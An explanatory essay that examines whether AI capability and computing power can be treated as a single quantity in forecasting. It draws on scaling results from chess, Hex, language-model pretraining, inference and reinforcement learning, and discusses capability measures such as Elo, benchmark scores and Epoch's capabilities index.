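# Can AI capability and computing power be treated as the same quantity in forecasting?

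## What does it mean to treat capability and computing power as the same quantity?

Capability is what an AI system can do, such as pass exams, write programs or win games. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation behind the system. These are different kinds of things, but many forecasters treat them as the same quantity. They project how fast compute will grow and infer the growth of capability directly from that projection, or they see that a model is clearly better than the last one and treat the improvement as equivalent to, say, a doubling of computing resources.

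Treating capability and computing power as the same quantity is tempting because anyone with the right figures can count compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at full speed for a hundred days, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real chips don't run at full speed the whole time, so real totals are lower. Because companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, forecasters can also make reasonable estimates of future compute.

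Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they run huge amounts of text through a model, measure how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The calculation this takes is called training compute, and developers do it once per model. Inference is running the finished model. Each answer requires further calculation, which grows with the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model reads and writes.

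Inference compute affects what a model can do, as well as what it costs to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a practice computer network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. No model that AISI tested could finish until the testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens. A tester with a smaller token budget would have concluded that the models lacked the ability. Longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed budget understates ability on the longest tasks first. We therefore can't say what a model can do without specifying how much compute it may use.

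Capability has no unit like the FLOP. The usual substitute is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls even the best benchmarks "narrow glimpses" of what AI can do. It gives the example of a test on which a bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0%, so the scores don't show how far apart they are. Most benchmarks also saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Computing power has both a unit and a long record, so a forecaster who wants to predict AI capability in 2030 would very much like to use it in place of capability.

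Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use compute to forecast capability. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and they assume that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. They derive that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. If that is right, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow can also forecast capability. However, this result depends heavily on the assumption that compute investment improves algorithms. That assumption rules out in advance a world in which software keeps improving itself without more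 hardware, which is one of the possibilities people most want forecasts about.

### The argument of 2010

The idea that capability moves in step with doublings of resources is older than current AI models. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "go foom". Their debate later became a book. In 2010, the LessWrong user rwallace argued in *The Curve of Capability* that AI would not go foom, starting with the example of memory chips.

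According to rwallace, each doubling of resources tends to bring about the same increase in capability. This rule generalizes from two memory upgrades. In the late 1980s, rwallace added half a megabyte to an Amiga 500 home computer, and in 2010 added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet the two felt about the same and had about the same practical benefit. rwallace's explanation is that each upgrade doubled the machine's memory, from half a megabyte to one and from 2,048 megabytes to 4,096.

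The post also covers chess and Go programs, chip design, rockets from Goddard to Apollo, nuclear weapons, the inputs to pure science, and the size of animal brains. The most telling case may be working time. A programmer can write a noticeably better program in two days than in one, and in two years than in one year, but nobody could tell a program that took 365 days from one that took 366. The resource changes from case to case (megabytes, processor speed, labour, energy, neurons), and so does the meaning of capability. Several of the judgements, like the one about the memory upgrades, rest on how an improvement felt. One commenter suspected that rwallace had noticed a resemblance between a few cases of diminishing returns and then gone looking for more. rwallace denied it, and did bring up the leap from ape to human as an exception to explain.

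If the rule holds, it matters for foom, because a machine improving its own design would have to double its resources for every step, and each doubling takes more resources than the one before. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, a writer trained in complexity theory (the study of how much more extra computing resources can achieve) considered a version of this. The writer assumed that machine intelligence grows at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its current level, so that every doubling of intelligence adds only a constant amount to the speed. Intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, which is only slightly faster than a straight line, and there is no explosion. The writer thought it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those seen in chess, but granted that nobody can know for sure.

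### The reply

In the most useful comment under rwallace's post, a reader broke the argument into steps, roughly as follows.

1. Some processes in the real world take an exponential amount of resources.
2. Suppose that, for these processes, capability and resources are roughly the same thing.
3. Then a "significant improvement in capability" is roughly a doubling of capability.
4. Since capability is standing in for resources, it is also roughly a doubling of resources.

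The commenter agreed that all of this describes certain cases, but added, "There are also other kinds of things."

The remark identifies the argument's weak point. The argument depends on the supposition in its second step, which the memory upgrades cannot establish. Suppose a combination lock has 20 on-off switches and can be opened only by trying settings one after another. It has 2^20 settings, about a million, and each additional switch doubles the number. A machine that runs twice as fast can search a 21-switch lock in the time the old machine needed for 20 switches. Its capability has doubled if we measure it by the number of settings it can try in that time, but has risen by only 5% if we measure it by the number of switches it can defeat. Capability and resources are the same quantity only under the first measure, which makes the rule that a significant improvement takes a doubling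 of resources true by definition. Under the second measure, the rule is a claim about the world, but capability and resources are then different quantities.

Not every process is like the lock. The commenter didn't list other kinds, but other readers did. Manfred suggested money, which for an ordinary saver earns returns in proportion to the sum invested, and the understanding of physics, where quantum mechanics kept proving useful in one field after another, including all of chemistry. Manfred also conceded that capability functions "get to do whatever the heck they want", because a person chooses what to count. This is a problem for any such list, and equally for rwallace's examples. Another reader accepted that whoever leads a competitive field probably faces diminishing returns, but saw no reason to think they are logarithmic in general just because they are in a few cases.

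JoshuaZ raised the strongest objection, which was that algorithms also improve. When cryptographers published a number called RSA-129 as a challenge to find its factors, a classic estimate was that the work would take around 10^15 years, or at least hundreds of years if computers kept getting faster. New factoring methods produced the answer far sooner. rwallace replied with a general form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: if a task is 5% of a job, even an infinitely fast method for that task improves the whole job by only about 5%. On this view, a large gain on one task makes little difference to the larger job it belongs to. Jordan, an applied mathematician, answered that applied mathematics is full of breakthroughs that sped up the major part of a problem, and that one can always invent a larger problem in which a solved one is a small part.

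I think Jordan has the stronger argument, because Amdahl's law limits the gain only once someone has defined the whole job. rwallace did not claim to have a rigorous model, only a sketch that combined Amdahl's law with the widely held belief that P differs from NP, meaning that for some problems, finding a solution is far harder than checking one.

### Three separate claims

People who treat capability and compute as one quantity may be committing themselves to any of three claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another:

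- (a) More compute reliably means more capability.
- (b) Each doubling of compute buys a fixed step in capability.
- (c) All progress, including progress that comes from better ideas, converts into an equivalent amount of compute.

The most modest of these claims is that more compute reliably helps. AISI's experience with token budgets supports it for inference compute, at least on long tasks. But compute helps only when a method can use it, and rwallace's own post contains a counterexample. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest Go programs relied on knowledge that their programmers had written in by hand, and some of them gained nothing from a faster processor. Extra speed began to improve play only when programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing out many partly random games.

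Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input doubles, so this is the same claim about fixed steps that rwallace made in 2010. On this view, intelligence rises very slowly as resources grow, so the two are not the same quantity, and a tenfold increase in spending produces much less than a tenfold increase in intelligence. A reader called Perplexed also pointed out in 2010 that "the same increase" can mean the same number of points or the same percentage. When pressed, rwallace chose the percentage, although the post's chess example is about points.

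Converting progress into compute is the boldest idea, and forecasters do it often. In presenting the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Epoch AI combined the trend in capability with data on the compute used to train different models, and separated the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. It found that each year developers need around a sixth of the training compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability. A model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train one year would take about 10^25 the next. A year of better software is therefore worth a sixfold increase in compute, or a little over two and a half doublings.

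A software gain can be converted into compute, even if the steps are unequal, as long as the old method would eventually have matched the new one with enough extra compute. For the hand-written Go programs that did not improve on faster processors, no amount of compute may have been enough to match tree search, in which case calling tree search "worth so many doublings" of their compute would be meaningless. A forecaster can therefore be right to convert software gains into compute for one period or family of methods and wrong to do so for another.

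Inferring compute from an observed jump in capability is even riskier than predicting capability from compute, because the jump may have other causes. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was so far ahead of the previous trend. Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Todd noted as some evidence that Mythos cost about five times more, which suggested a model about five times larger. But Anthropic had also been lagging on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and might merely have caught up. AI might also have been learning general skills for working as an agent on tasks with many steps, which would improve its results on many benchmarks. Todd doubted another explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers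 so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

These explanations fit the same jump but lead to very different forecasts. If the jump came from an unusually large training run, the next model should look less impressive, because the run brought forward capabilities that would have arrived later anyway and the company cannot keep repeating it. If agents are picking up general skills, the acceleration should continue.

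## With the method held fixed, what does a doubling of compute buy?

A jump like the one Claude Mythos made is hard to explain because developers usually change the method and the compute at the same time. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the program or training recipe the same, varying the compute, and recording the score. Over the middle of the range, most results fit one of two formulas.

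With a logarithmic return, capability C depends on compute R as follows:

C = a + b · log2(R)

Each doubling of compute adds b points, whatever the starting level. With a power-law return, the formula is

C = k · R^β

and each doubling multiplies capability by 2^β. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double capability. If β is 1, capability doubles whenever compute does, and the two really are the same quantity in different units. "Capability equals resources" is therefore a special case of the power law.

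In the 2010 thread, rwallace in effect chose the power law by telling Perplexed that each doubling brings the same percentage increase. rwallace described the curve as a straight line on a log-log graph and gave chip design as perhaps the clearest example, because repeated doublings of input give repeated doublings of output. They also recalled a rule of thumb from manufacturing that a factory improves by about 20% each time it doubles the number of items it has made, which is a power law with β of about 0.26.

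rwallace's example of "foom" was growth in which each doubling takes half the time of the one before, but a straight line on a log-log graph doesn't rule this out. Suppose that a machine's capability is the speed at which it gains resources, and that this speed grows as R^2. Each doubling of R then takes exactly half as long as the previous one, although the graph of speed against resources is perfectly straight. Only a line with β of 1 or less prevents the doublings from speeding up, so the argument needs a measured value of β.

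### Elo points and odds

Both formulas can describe the same facts, depending on how someone writes down the score. The Elo system for rating chess players shows this well. Only the difference D between two ratings matters, and the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Dividing the stronger player's expected score by the weaker player's gives the odds in favour of the stronger player, 10^(D/400), where D is the lead in points. Each 70 points of lead multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A 70-point lead therefore gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, or an expected score of about 60%, and a 140-point lead gives odds of about 2.2 to 1.

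If each doubling of compute adds 70 Elo points, the return is logarithmic on the rating scale, with b = 70. Each doubling also multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.5, so the odds grow as R^0.58. Dividing the points gained from a tenfold increase in compute by 400 gives the exponent β. A program that gained 400 points per tenfold increase, or about 120 per doubling, would have odds exactly proportional to its compute.

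*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same conversion, treating a logarithmic rise in Elo as a power law in "Bradley-Terry strength", a number assigned to each player so that the ratio of two players' numbers gives the odds that the first beats the second. The next section discusses whether Elo points or odds should count as capability.

### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. Each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplies the number of positions to examine, so search depth grows only with the logarithm of compute. An extra ply adds about 200 Elo points on average, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). If a ply multiplies the work by six, it takes about 2.6 doublings of compute, so each doubling should add about 77 points.

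Direct measurements come from programs that play against copies of themselves with more time. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, publish such results on a wiki page called *Useful data*. In one match, one copy had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the other had eight times as long. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 points. Eight times the compute is three doublings, so each added about 73 points on average. This is close to the 70 in the example above, but the gain depends on the speed of play. For ten-second games, two other matches together imply a gain of about 393 points for eight times the time, or 131 per doubling.

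The gain per doubling also shrinks within a single series of tests. In tests discussed in the TalkChess forum thread *Doubling of time control*, the chess program Komodo played itself over eight successive doublings of thinking time, starting from ten seconds a game. The gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points, whereas a logarithmic return would have given the same gain each time.

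Part of the reason is that two nearly perfect players draw most of their games, however much faster one of them is. Uri Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a TalkChess post from March 2026, that a doubling of speed used to add something like 70 Elo points but adds almost nothing for today's top programs. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, testers can lower the draw rate, and so widen the Elo gap, by starting games from positions that clearly favour one side. The number b therefore depends on the choice of openings and opponents as well as on the program. Kai Laskos had estimated the rating at which further doublings would stop helping in *Doubling of time control*, but in 2020 he gave up on such estimates and resolved to stop discussing the gain from a doubling in general terms.

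### Six decades of programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers a much longer period, fitting a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of compute for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and compute accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. Go programs gained 246 points per tenfold increase, but compute accounted for only 49% of the variation.

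They found logarithmic returns outside games as well. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error of three-day temperature forecasts in the United States by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. It added 6.7 points to a 0-to-100 score for predicting the shapes of proteins, though they could find compute figures for only five models. At the oil company BP, it added 43 percentage points to the success rate of exploratory offshore wells, after they corrected for the easiest sites running out. The oil trend cannot continue for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

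These results don't hold the method fixed. The chess line passes through 31 different programs, and later programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines, so its slope may include some gains from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues reply that experiments in each field have shown that compute causes improvement. American weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast gets better. Such experiments show that compute helps, but not that the slope measures the effect of compute alone. The match with Stockfish's 73 points in one-minute games is reassuring, though partly luck, since ten-second games gave a much higher figure.

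Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data and got tiny exponents, including 0.05 for chess. The 0.05 is the exponent of the rating itself, so it doesn't contradict the exponent of about 0.6 that comes from converting their 242 points into odds. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the 0.05 without changing the prediction for any game. The exponent for odds would stay the same, so it is the one to use.

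### Training against thinking time in Hex

An experimenter needs a small problem to vary compute over many orders of magnitude while holding the method fixed. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself, using tree search to improve its moves. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them with about 700 million games.

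On every board, as training compute increased, the best available rating stayed flat near random play, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. Jones says that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games, though 500 points per tenfold increase implies about 70%. He compares this to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with 200 draws beats one with 100 draws two times in three. The odds equal the ratio of the draws, so in the toy game capability measured by odds is the same quantity as compute.

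| Test | Compute that varied | Elo per doubling | Odds multiply by | β for odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, first doubling | thinking time | 144 | 2.3 | 1.20 |
| Komodo, eighth doubling | thinking time | 51 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| Stockfish, ten-second games | thinking time | 131 | 2.1 | 1.09 |
| Stockfish, one-minute games | thinking time | 73 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | computing speed | 73 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
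| AlphaZero on Hex | training | 150 | 2.4 | 1.25 |

The exponent is above 1 in some cases and below 1 in others, and for Komodo it crosses 1 within a single series. Similar games can still have similar exponents. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, which has many more possible moves per turn, and found nearly identical exponents.

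Jones also tested whether compute spent in training can replace compute spent during play. He took trained 9×9 players and varied their search from 1 to 512 positions. To reach the same rating, a player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. The result surprised him because play seemed to need so much less compute than training. He explains that search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the player across all of them.

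### The pretraining laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model has no opponent to beat. Most of its training compute traditionally went into pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, and researchers measured the result by the pretraining loss. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which described this loss L as a power law:

L = (R0 / R)^0.05

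Here R is training compute and R0 is a constant. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, a cut of about 3.4%. Halving the loss would take twenty doublings, or roughly a million times the compute.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the size of the model (N parameters) from the amount of text (D tokens):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

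Training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a formula for a model's prediction error, with a constant plus one term that shrinks as N grows and another that shrinks as D grows. More compute can't lower the constant, because human text is partly unpredictable. The paper's main practical finding was that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and should increase model size and training text in equal proportion.

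For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the compute, split equally between a larger model and more text, lowers the predicted loss to about 1.91. This cuts the whole loss by only 1.3%, but the part above the floor by 10%. Halving the part above the floor takes about a hundred times the compute, whereas halving the whole loss under the 2020 formula takes a million times. The two formulas describe similar models, and much of the difference comes from measuring loss from the floor in one case and from zero in the other.

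These laws let developers plan a large training run from a series of small ones, and most early forecasts that used compute were based on them. They cover only pretraining, though, and developers now also spend heavily in other ways.

### Compute spent on the task

The threshold of 30 million tokens on AISI's practice network comes from *More compute, more capability* (2026), a larger AISI study of inference compute that measured how models' scores changed as their token budgets increased. The tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

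AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 in two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps on a corporate network and one with 7 steps on an industrial network. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%.

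The share of a benchmark that a model completes seems to grow logarithmically with compute, while the length of task it can complete seems to follow a power law. AISI estimated the length of cyber task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A sevenfold increase in length for a twentyfold increase in tokens gives an exponent β of about 0.65, so each doubling of the budget lengthens the tasks by a little over half.

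The two shapes are compatible for much the same reason that Elo and odds are. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. If a benchmark contains about as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, and so on, then each doubling of the token budget brings about the same number of new tasks within reach, and the score rises in equal steps. If most of the tasks were short, the curve would flatten early, even with the same model and the same number of tokens.

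Extra tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a cybersecurity benchmark, yet doubling the limit to 5 million brought almost no further successes. On an easier benchmark, gains in the success rate began to slow sharply after only 150,000 tokens. On a healthcare benchmark, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written, and little when feedback is weak. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older models did, so results from an older model may not carry over.

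A larger compute budget can let an agent think harder about a problem, or it can let the agent finish a long task it could already do. The 2026 forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two effects. A long task takes a minimum number of steps, and a budget below that minimum cuts the agent off before it can finish. In a reply, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noted that at low budgets the time horizon grows faster than in proportion to compute. By eye, some models had exponents of 5 or more, so doubling compute would multiply the horizon by at least 32. At high budgets the returns are poor. A forecaster who measures β on one part of this curve and uses it on another can be wrong by a very large factor.

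How tokens are counted matters less. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents with budgets of 100 million tokens per task, includes tokens that a model rereads from its stored context. Leaving them out would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its shape. Changing the unit of compute by any constant factor has the same effect, because it changes a in the logarithmic formula but not b.

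### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

Since late 2024, developers have put more and more compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is how they make reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives the best-known estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning (RL) compute. It starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis that spans a factor of about 100. Across that range, inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000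 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. The training curve of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, roughly agrees, rising from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000. Comparisons of o1 with o3, and of o3 with GPT-5, also fit the pattern, with ten times the RL compute giving about the same gain as three times the inference compute.

Ord then extended the chain to pretraining. He equated 100 times the training compute with about 1,000 times the inference compute, and concluded that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times the RL compute. He credits the equivalence between training and inference to Jones and to a later study by Villalobos and Atkinson. But Jones's own rate, 15 times the search for every 10 times the training, gives 225 times for two tenfold steps. Using 225 instead of 1,000 lowers the RL requirement from a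 million to about 50,000. That is still enormous, but the twentyfold difference shows how fast an error grows when exchange rates are multiplied.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to Ord, that this evidence is thin. OpenAI left the numbers off the axes of the original graphs, and outsiders can read only a few points from them. The slope also depends on the RL method. In one set of experiments at much smaller scale, one method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks, so improvements in RL since o1 could have made Ord's figure out of date. The measured slope applies to OpenAI's method of 2024 and 2025, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a constant of RL.

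Even the shape of the curve is in dispute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

S = S0 + (A − S0) / (1 + (Rmid / R)^B)

As RL compute R increases, the score S rises from S0 toward a ceiling A, and it is halfway there at Rmid. When R is far below Rmid, the gain over S0 is close to a power law in R with exponent B. Around Rmid, the curve is nearly straight if R is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and near the ceiling it is flat. An experimenter who measures only one part of the curve could report any of these three shapes.

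Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-curve against a logarithmic line. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and found them almost indistinguishable. Then they continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic line, but one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so the line predicted scores that were too high. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in the computer game Craftax, no single logarithmic line described the best score for a given amount of compute over the whole of training. The paper argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments.

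### Which curves can be added?

All of these curves have roughly the same form. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord describes every kind of compute scaling as steady gains from exponentially increasing inputs. It is therefore tempting to add up all the FLOP, call the total "resources" and read off one return. The formulas don't allow this in general. Suppose that a score depends on pretraining compute P, reinforcement-learning compute L and inference compute I in the logarithmic way:

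S = a + p · log2(P) + q · log2(L) + r · log2(I)

This formula adds the score gains from P, L and I, not their FLOP. Doubling L adds q points whether L is a tenth of the developer's compute or half of it. A single measure of resources would have to be a weighted product of P, L and I, with weights measured on the same test.

Ord's figures show how misleading total training compute can be. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If each tenfold increase in RL compute keeps adding the same number of points, a graph of score against total training compute would seem to show the model improving with little extra compute and then slowing abruptly, although the return to RL had not changed.

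The product formula has limits. Jones's players could not reduce their search below one position, and scores on some benchmarks level off whatever the budget. The kinds of compute also affect one another. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer chains of thought, so r depends on L. RL can also reduce the gain from extra attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL on mathematics, the models often solved more problems than before on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL improved both results.

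Compute acts as one quantity within pretraining because developers can use Hoffmann and colleagues' results to divide it between model size and text. It can also act as one quantity across pretraining and RL if the developer always divides compute between them in the best way. Under the formula above, the best shares are constant, in the ratio of p to q, and the score then rises by p + q points for each doubling of the total. A forecaster who uses a single figure for training compute is therefore assuming that these shares stay roughly constant, but they changed in 2024 and 2025. RL started as a tiny fraction of training compute, and by July 2025 xAI was showing a chart in which Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Inference needs separate treatment because it uses compute again for every task.

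## Is there a scale on which "twice as capable" means anything?

Every formula for the return to compute needs a number for capability. People have measured capability in Elo points, test scores, task lengths and loss, and a model that looks slightly better than its predecessor on one of these can look several times better on another. Whether "twice as capable" means anything depends on the kind of scale used.

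### Order, steps and ratios

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Someone who dips a hand into three basins of water can rank them as cold, warm and hot without knowing whether the gap between cold and warm equals the gap between warm and hot.

An interval scale also has equal steps. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The ratio of the two readings is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit, because the scales set zero at different temperatures and neither zero means an absence of heat.

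A ratio scale has a true zero. The Kelvin scale, for example, starts at absolute zero. On it, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C. Any other scale that starts at absolute zero gives the same 3.5%.

The claim that more compute means more capability needs only an ordinal scale. The claim that each doubling of compute adds a fixed amount of capability needs an interval scale, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether two increases are equal. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale, the most demanding of the three, and so does a forecast that treats a significant improvement as a doubling of capability and therefore of resources.

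In August 2026, a critic of AI measurement argued that none of the usual measures of AI capability has steps that represent equal gains, so a graph can't settle whether progress is speeding up or stalling. A test score reflects capability only if the test accurately measures some narrow skill and that skill tracks what people care about. These two links can be rough for a ranking, but they must be nearly exact for equal steps or ratios to be meaningful.

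Suppose Ann gets 8 out of 10 on a mathematics test and Ben gets 5. Ann is probably better at mathematics. She is 1.6 times as good by marks, 2.5 times as good by mistakes (she made two and he made five), and four times as good by the odds of a right answer (4 to 1 for her and 1 to 1 for him). All three calculations are correct, and nothing about mathematics determines which figure to use.

Games come closest to being an exception, because being good at chess mostly means winning. The odds of winning have a true zero, so doubling them is meaningful, and Elo points, which are logarithms of those odds, have equal steps. A forecaster can reasonably use either as the measure of capability in chess, as long as they say which. But today's best programs would not lose to a human in any number of games, so their odds of winning are practically infinite, and few players would call them infinitely better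 at chess. Outside games, odds are a weaker measure of capability. A model that outscores another on a coding test 999 times in 1,000 is not obviously a thousand times better at programming.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is the share of questions a model gets right. Scores form a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but not for measuring ability. Epoch AI publishes scores for OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition, and for FrontierMath, which is far harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 7% on the first and 1% on the second. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% and 27%. If ratios of scores measured ability, GPT-5 would be 13 times as capable on the easier benchmark and 27 times as capable on the harder one. Yet it gained 84 percentage points on the easier benchmark and only 26 on the harder one.

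Equal increases in a score needn't be equal gains in value. An autopilot that makes the right decision 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all of an autopilot's value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that proposes scientific discoveries might be worth a great deal if 1% of its proposals worked, and going from 1% to 2% would add less value than going from 0% to 1%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

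Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that models could be compared after individual benchmarks had saturated. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the current size of the index as 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

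score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Apart from the slope, this is the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit the scores, without using release dates or compute.

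A benchmark's slope determines how many ECI points a given gain in score takes. The benchmarks WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The size of each step also depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch chose because it is simple and roughly matches how scores rise. Under this curve, with the slope set to 1, rises from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88%, 88% to 95% and 95% to 98% each count as a gain of one unit. If Epoch had applied the cumulative bell curve, which has nearly the same shape, to the same answers, the rise from 95% to 98% would count for about 30% less than the rise from 50% to 73%.

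Testing the same models on several benchmarks can partly determine a capability scale, because the curves relating capability to score must give each model the same capability on every benchmark. But this works only if every benchmark has the same curve, shifted and stretched. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

The critic concedes that choosing a different reasonable curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models more than the overall picture. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. Rank would be a poor measure of progress, because a company could climb a hundred places by releasing a hundred tiny upgrades. The similarity between the graphs suggests that the general upward trend is solid and depends little on the step sizes.

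Ratios of ECI scores mean nothing, and Epoch AI warns that absolute values are meaningless on their own. On the scale of its 2025 paper, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, a lead of 46%. Epoch later rescaled the index for convenience so that the two models scored 150 and 130, which reduced the lead to 15%. Epoch does defend comparing differences between scores, saying that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

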